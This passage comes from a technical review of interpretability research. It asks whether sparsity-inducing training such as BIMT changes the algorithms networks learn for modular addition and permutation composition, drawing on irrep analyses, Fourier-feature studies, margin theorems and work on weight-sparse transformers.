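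| Irreps in the score | Correct answer | Best wrong answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron and sign | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Tetrahedron and cube | 6 | 0 | 6 |

As on S5, adding the sign raises the margin from 2 to 3. This may be why the network kept a sign neuron even though its 24 nonzero values incur as much L1 penalty as three ordinary matrix entries of the same size.

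Adding the cube helps even more, because its character of −1 for a single exchange cancels the tetrahedron's +1, and the tetrahedron's −1 for four-cycles cancels the cube's +1. Doubling the tetrahedron's weight instead would give a margin of only 4. These scores are idealized, and nobody has measured the BIMT network's logits, but they make a mixture of the tetrahedron, cube and sign irreps seem unsurprising.

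*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives theoretical support for this. It studies networks that reach the largest possible margin for a given total size of their weights, a kind of solution that very weak regularization favours. For a wide network with one hidden layer and neurons that square their input, it proves that every neuron in the best solution belongs to a single irrep, and that every irrep except the trivial one has at least one neuron. On S4, the best solution would therefore contain the sign, triangle, tetrahedron and cube irreps.

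Morwani and colleagues also note that some networks fit all the data without sparse Fourier features, but with a smaller margin. So networks don't need irreps to be accurate, but learn them because of which accurate solutions training favors. BIMT's penalty could in principle favor different ones. The theorem measures the size of the weights by summing the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, whereas an L1 penalty measures it differently. The theorem also assumes a weak penalty, and BIMT's is not weak. We can therefore use the theorem to predict what a certain kind of network will learn without a length penalty, but not what BIMT will find.

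Networks trained without a length penalty also learn mixtures of irreps on this group, so a mixture alone isn't evidence of a new algorithm. In the networks that He and colleagues trained on S4, different neurons learned different irreps. They learned the larger irreps more often, even though Ω, the quantity that training increases, can be up to 1.7 times as high for the sign irrep as for the two three-dimensional ones. These networks had no learned embedding, so we can't compare their proportions of irreps with those in the nine BIMT neurons.

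Wu and colleagues also trained their ordinary S4 networks on 80% of the table, so those networks are a closer match to the BIMT network in that respect. But the permuted-vector explanation failed for nearly half of them, so if it failed for the BIMT network too, we would learn little about the penalty.

### The missing measurement

Liu and colleagues measured the embedding's share in one of the five irreps. The most useful next step would be to measure all five, separately for each neuron. Wu and colleagues began their analysis this way, assigning a hidden neuron to an irrep if the irrep explained more than about 90% of the variance in each of the neuron's three sets of weights.

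The sign neuron's shares are already clear, and neurons 14 and 15 have no tetrahedron component. The interesting results would come from neurons 8 and 10 and the group of four, which must supply the 44% that lies in the tetrahedron block.

If nearly every neuron belongs to a single irrep, the embedding has the same features as ordinary networks, in coordinates that are easy to read. It would resemble the addition network, whose circles lie on individual neurons. If several neurons are constant on cosets but split between two irreps, like those in the 50% rows, the penalty may have selected coset features that ordinary training doesn't produce.

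The second result would still need a check on the hidden layer. An L1 penalty can lead the network to mix two features in the embedding, because the mixture has more zeros, and the next layer can separate them again. For example, the coset function in the second row of the table of subgroups has only eight nonzero values, while its triangle and tetrahedron parts have 16 each. We would therefore need to compute each input's total contribution to every active hidden neuron, and test whether that contribution belongs to one irrep and is constant on cosets. The hidden neurons are the right place to make the comparison because they had both properties in ordinary networks.

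Even that would describe only what enters the hidden layer. Liu and colleagues don't report removing any modules from this network or analyzing its hidden neurons or logits, so we don't know how it would perform without its sign neuron. If the sign only increases the margin, as it seems to in ordinary networks on S5, accuracy should stay high. If accuracy collapsed, that would suggest that the other eight neurons can't separate even from odd permutations without the sign neuron, and that the network divides the computation differently from those ordinary networks.

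They also show no embedding for a permutation network trained with plain L1 or without a penalty. Plain L1 also favors sparse coordinates, so an L1 network might have the same coset patterns. The total share in each irrep would allow a direct comparison with an ordinary network, even if that network's embedding looked tangled.

KindXiaoming's public repository also has a notebook for this experiment, so retraining the network and computing 9 × 5 = 45 shares would be a small job. Repeating this with many random seeds would be better, since Liu and colleagues examined only one permutation network in detail and the irreps in ordinary networks vary from seed to seed.

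## When training is changed in other ways, does the algorithm change?

No published study appears to compare BIMT with ordinary training under matched conditions on modular addition or permutation composition. The closest evidence comes from experiments that used BIMT on another task or used modular addition but changed the training in some other way.

### BIMT on handwritten digits

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits under the same five training conditions that Liu and colleagues had compared on their regression problem. Nainani used an automated search to look for the part of each network that detects closed circles. The search runs the network on a 3 and replaces one neuron's activation at a time with its value for an 8, which differs from a 3 mainly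 in its closed loops. The circuit consists of the neurons whose replaced activations bring the output closest to the output for an 8. A second search used the same method to look for the part that detects straight lines.

| Training | Logit difference between circuit and network, circles | The same, straight lines | Sparsity of the circle circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% |
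| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% |

Most of the improvement came with L1 alone. For straight lines, the difference between L1 and BIMT is well within the error margins. Those margins come from resampling the images, apparently with only one trained network per penalty, so they don't include variation between seeds. Small weights also tend to produce small logits, and the measure doesn't correct for this, so part of the gap between the penalized networks and the unpenalized one may just be a difference in scale.

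The measure compares each circuit with the network it came from. This comparison can show that circuits in BIMT networks are easier to isolate, which is useful for interpretability, but not whether two networks recognize circles in the same way. Digit recognition also has no known algorithm to use as a reference.

### Spreading one computation over more neurons

The best-controlled comparison on modular addition comes from Sager and colleagues, in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They changed only how training shares the learning signal among neurons. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and learned from 60% of the addition table modulo 31. At each step, training uses a gradient to adjust each neuron's incoming weights, and the paper calls the length of that gradient the neuron's credit. In one of the two conditions, Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients in the first hidden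 layer so that every neuron had the same credit, without changing any gradient's direction. The data, initial weights and optimizer were the same in both conditions.

To measure how widely the computation spreads, they took the length aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weight vector and calculated

effective number of neurons = (Σ aⱼ)² ÷ Σ aⱼ².

The effective number of neurons is 256 if all the lengths are equal, and 1 if only one is nonzero. Ordinary training gave about 154 effective neurons and left about 84 neurons nearly unused, while equal credit gave 254 and left none unused.

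The unused neurons result from an interaction between Adam and weight decay. Adam's step size depends little on the overall size of the signal it receives, so a neuron with a weak gradient still gets full-sized updates. If the weight decay is stronger than the gradient, those updates mostly shrink the neuron's weights. Sager and colleagues confirmed this by adjusting the decay separately for each neuron without changing the gradients, which spread the computation just as widely.

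They then checked whether both kinds of network still used the Fourier algorithm.

| Measure | Ordinary | Equal credit |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons out of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Logit variance explained by clock terms | 57% | 42% |
| Held-out sums that the fitted clock terms get right | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with only the six strongest input frequencies | 86% | 69% |
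| Accuracy without those six | 19% | 46% |
| Share of a neuron's input weights at its main frequency | 67% | 88% |

The fitted formula classifies every held-out sum correctly on its own, which is strong evidence that both networks contain the same kind of solution. The logits of an equal-credit network also correlate with those of an ordinary network about as well as the logits of two ordinary networks correlate with each other.

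The two networks differ in their Fourier features, though. The equal-credit network depends less on its six strongest frequencies, so it spreads the computation over more frequencies as well as more neurons. If we treat the frequencies as settings of the algorithm, the two networks use the same algorithm with different settings and divide the computation differently among their neurons.

A network can apparently spread its computation across more neurons without the two-point drop in accuracy. When Sager and colleagues introduced equal credit after a network had generalized, the effective share of neurons rose from 61% to 99% and test accuracy was still 99.7%.

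They repeated the redistribution on the permutations of five objects. The effective share was 75% when groups of four neurons shared one rescaling factor, 85% when pairs shared one, and 97% when every neuron had its own. This shows that training can change the layout of a permutation network, but it doesn't show whether the network keeps the same irreps, because the algorithm checks cover only modular addition.

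Equal credit spreads the computation across more neurons, whereas BIMT concentrates it. In layers of 2,048 neurons, Sager and colleagues removed neurons one at a time for as long as accuracy stayed above 95%. This left 33 to 98 neurons in ordinary networks and 138 to 229 in equal-credit networks. Closer to BIMT were networks in which each neuron had an extra trainable strength that decayed during training, where only 14 to 22 neurons were left. The size of a circuit therefore depends heavily on the training method, and a very small circuit isn't by itself a sign of a new algorithm.

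### Fourier features survive many changes, with some exceptions

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, changed the size of the initial weights. Large initial weights led to grokking on addition modulo 113, and small ones led to steady learning without a long delay. To compare the features, they took the Fourier coefficients W of each neuron's weights and computed

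concentration = Σ W⁴ ÷ (Σ W²)².

The result is 1/n for n equally strong waves, so it is 1 for a single wave and 1/2 for two. A neuron that uses the cosine and sine of one frequency should therefore score about 1/2. The averages were 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning, so both kinds of training produced neurons that mostly use one frequency.

But the networks differed greatly in how many weights they could lose. With small initial weights and ten times the usual weight decay, Manning-Coe and colleagues could delete 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. In these networks, the concentration fell by almost a factor of ten, and the researchers conclude that the Fourier representation was breaking down. With 30% more weight decay, the networks did not learn at all.

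This is a reason to be cautious about arguing that Fourier features must survive a strong penalty. But a low concentration could mean only that each neuron mixes many frequencies, while weighted sums of the neurons still produce clean waves. The network that Liu and colleagues trained with BIMT doesn't seem to have reached this point, because two of its modules have circles on individual embedding neurons.

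Recurrent networks also learn the Fourier algorithm, although they read the two numbers, a and b, one after the other. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one on addition modulo 113 and found the same six frequencies in its embedding, hidden states and output weights. The embedding and output weights each needed only 12 dimensions for perfect accuracy, as expected with one cosine and one sine per frequency. Waves in a + b matched the corresponding parts of the final hidden state with a relative error of less than 2%.

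Rangamani also removed frequencies from the output weights. Removing any one frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, but removing several together reduced it much more.

| Frequencies removed | Frequencies left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 87.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 0 | 0.9% |

The BIMT network kept 15–34% accuracy with two of its three modules, and this ordinary recurrent network kept 28.3% with two frequencies. The networks differ in modulus and architecture, but their similar accuracies support the idea that the BIMT network is fragile because it has so few frequencies.

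Networks still learn sparse or single-frequency Fourier features under several other changes to training. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports these features in a transformer and in networks with two different activation functions, with one seed each. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) builds a network by adding neurons in stages, and the resulting weights on modular addition are also waves. In *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026), a penalty that counteracts growing norms gives each of the 48 frequencies modulo 97 its own cluster of about ten neurons, so a penalty can increase the number of frequencies as well as reduce it.

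Dropout is the clearest exception among these changes. It turns off random neurons during training, so the network has to store information redundantly. Nanda and colleagues measured how unevenly their networks' embeddings spread over the frequencies, on a scale from 0 (evenly) to 1 (all in one frequency). Networks with weight decay scored 0.55–0.80, and those with dropout scored only 0.19–0.26. When dropout turned off half of the neurons at each step, accuracy still exceeded 99.95%, and clock terms at five to seven frequencies explained 86–89% of the variance in the logits. The outputs of these networks look like the Fourier algorithm's even though their embeddings are not sparse. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the networks needed redundancy and perhaps more training. L1 discourages redundancy, so we expect BIMT to have the opposite effect.

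### Which solution does a penalty prefer?

Morwani and colleagues' work on the margin gives the strongest theoretical reason to expect a different solution. It builds on an earlier theorem about training with a penalty on a norm, a standard measure of the total size of the weights. As the penalty approaches zero, the margin of the best solution to the training problem approaches the largest possible for weights of a given size. The theorem holds for any norm, so a different norm may favour a different solution.

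They work out the best solution for one particular norm, on networks without an embedding whose neurons square their input. Let ωᵢ be the vector of all the weights into and out of neuron i. Their norm is

(Σ |ωᵢ|³)^(1/3),

where |ωᵢ| is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. For addition modulo a prime p and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, they prove that every neuron in the best solution has a single frequency, that its outgoing phase is the sum of its two incoming phases, and that the network uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

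The proof starts with one neuron. Its average contribution to the margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies. Each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the weights from a, the weights from b and the outgoing weights. The sum of squares is the same for the weights and their Fourier coefficients. If this sum is held fixed and split equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2√2. The two products then add up to only 71% of the original contribution, so it is better for the neuron to use one frequency.

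This step fails for L1, because a Fourier transform changes the sum of absolute values. The length penalty also depends on the neurons' positions, which aren't part of the theorem. Morwani and colleagues therefore prove which solution is best under one norm, but they don't prove that a different one is best under L1 or a length penalty.

Their example of an accurate network without sparse Fourier features is a lookup table. It has two neurons for every pair (a, b). Let x be 1 if the first input is a and 0 otherwise, and let y be the same for the second input and b. The two neurons together contribute

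(x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 = xy

to the correct answer, which is 1 only when both inputs match. Each weight vector has one nonzero entry per input, so its Fourier transform is spread evenly over all frequencies.

An L1 penalty might favor this table, because many of the table's weights are zero and almost none of a wave's are. To check, we can calculate how much weight each solution needs for a margin of 1 when p = 59. The Fourier networks below have eight neurons per frequency, enough to cancel every unwanted term. For each norm, we use the best balance between incoming and outgoing weights. Values should be compared only within a column.

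| Network | Neurons | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Sum of squared weights | Sum of cubed neuron lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 6,962 | 13,160 | 8,290 | 9,040 |
| All 29 frequencies | 232 | 5,330 | 850 | 1,640 |
| Frequencies 1, 4 and 16 | 24 | 1,640 | 780 | 4,450 |
| Frequency 1 only | 8 | 3,190 | 8,840 | 294,000 |

The last column agrees with the theorem, since the network with all 29 frequencies needs the least weight. Under L1, the network with three frequencies has the smallest penalty of the four and the lookup table has the largest. This ranking is due to the number of neurons. Replacing one neuron with eight whose weights are half as large leaves the output and the sum of cubes unchanged, but makes the L1 penalty four times as large.

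With the length penalty, the lookup table is still penalized more than the three-frequency network, however each is arranged. The penalty on each connection is between 0.5 and 2.5 per unit of weight, so the total is at most 4,100 for the three-frequency network and at least 6,580 for the table. Some other solution might have a lower penalty than all four, and BIMT networks also have an embedding and a second hidden layer. But changing the norm seems more likely to reduce the number of frequencies than to replace the Fourier algorithm with a table.

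An L1 penalty could change the features more for permutation composition than for modular addition. A wave of any frequency modulo 59 is zero for at most one number, so a feature can't be both a wave and sparse. But some of the sparsest coset features on the permutations of four objects mix two irreps. An L1 penalty could favour those mixtures, though no published theorem seems to show whether it does.

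Experiments suggest that the exact form of the features depends on the setup. In Morwani and colleagues' networks trained on addition modulo 71, neurons that squared their input and were trained with the penalty from the theorem had almost exactly one frequency each. ReLU neurons trained with an ordinary squared penalty each had about 90% of their strength at one frequency. The activation function and the penalty both changed, so we can't tell which caused the difference.

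The theorem also requires a minimum width. For p = 59 this is 232 neurons, probably many more than are active in a sparse BIMT network. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that in the extreme case of one neuron, training doesn't have to settle on a single frequency.

### Can a network with an L1 penalty learn the Fourier algorithm?

Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking when they replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty in their transformer, and they guessed that L1 prevents the Fourier algorithm from forming. If this were true in general, length-penalized networks would need another algorithm.

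*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a different explanation. After a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its weights. Weight decay resists this more strongly as the weights grow, but L1's resistance doesn't increase, so L1 may be too weak to stop the growth. The logits can then become so large that rounding errors remove the remaining learning signal. On this account, L1 fails to restrain the weights and doesn't necessarily work against Fourier features. The paper also finds sparse Fourier features in attention-free networks that generalized without weight decay, which shows that weight decay isn't what creates the features.

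Simpler networks also generalize with an L1 penalty. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. It generalized with an L1 penalty much as it did with a squared one. They prove that, under some conditions, the delay before generalization is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the penalty strength. With the L1 penalty, the sum of squared weights grew even as the network generalized.

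That experiment shows when the network generalizes but doesn't identify the features it learns. The circles in Liu and colleagues' BIMT network are better evidence about features under L1, because the length penalty includes an L1 penalty. Together, these results make it unlikely that L1 prevents networks without attention from learning Fourier features.

### Sparse and dense language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested sparsity on a larger scale. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. At the same overall loss, circuits in the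 sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

A smaller circuit doesn't imply a different algorithm. The search removes individual neurons and channels, so a dense model that spreads one quantity over many of them will appear to need a large circuit. Some of the 16-fold difference in circuit size may therefore come from the choice of axes, as with the embeddings of ordinary addition networks.

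Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found a similar difference for individual weights. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters and tested the rule on new text. The rules were reliable for 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. This too is evidence about how readable the weights are, but it doesn't show whether the models share an algorithm.

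Another of Gao and colleagues' experiments bears more directly on that question. A sparse model had to decide whether a list of numbers needed one closing bracket or two. Its circuit detected opening brackets, averaged that signal over the preceding text and compared the average with a threshold. If this description is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. Both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability made these mistakes. The dense models were not trained to match the sparse one, so the shared weakness suggests that they use the same method, although other methods based on averages could fail in the same way.

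Gao and colleagues also built "bridges" between a trained dense model and a new sparse one. Before every attention layer and every hidden layer, an encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back. The encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values, and the decoder is linear. Training rewards two things:

- The encoder and decoder must predict one model's activations from the other's.
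- If a computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other, the output must stay close to that of the dense model.

They then changed one channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. Changing a channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second test, the effect was in the expected direction but weaker.

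These results show that a sparse model can learn to follow a dense model's computation, at least in part. They are weak evidence about what sparse networks learn by themselves, because the training rewards the sparse model for matching the dense one, and training with a length penalty does not.

A bridge could still help compare BIMT with ordinary training if we fitted it after both networks had finished learning and kept their weights fixed. If linear maps could carry activations from one network to the other and the answers stayed correct, the two networks would have the same intermediate quantities at that stage. But two networks that follow the same steps at different frequencies would fail this test, because no linear map can turn a circle of frequency 1 into a circle of frequency 4.
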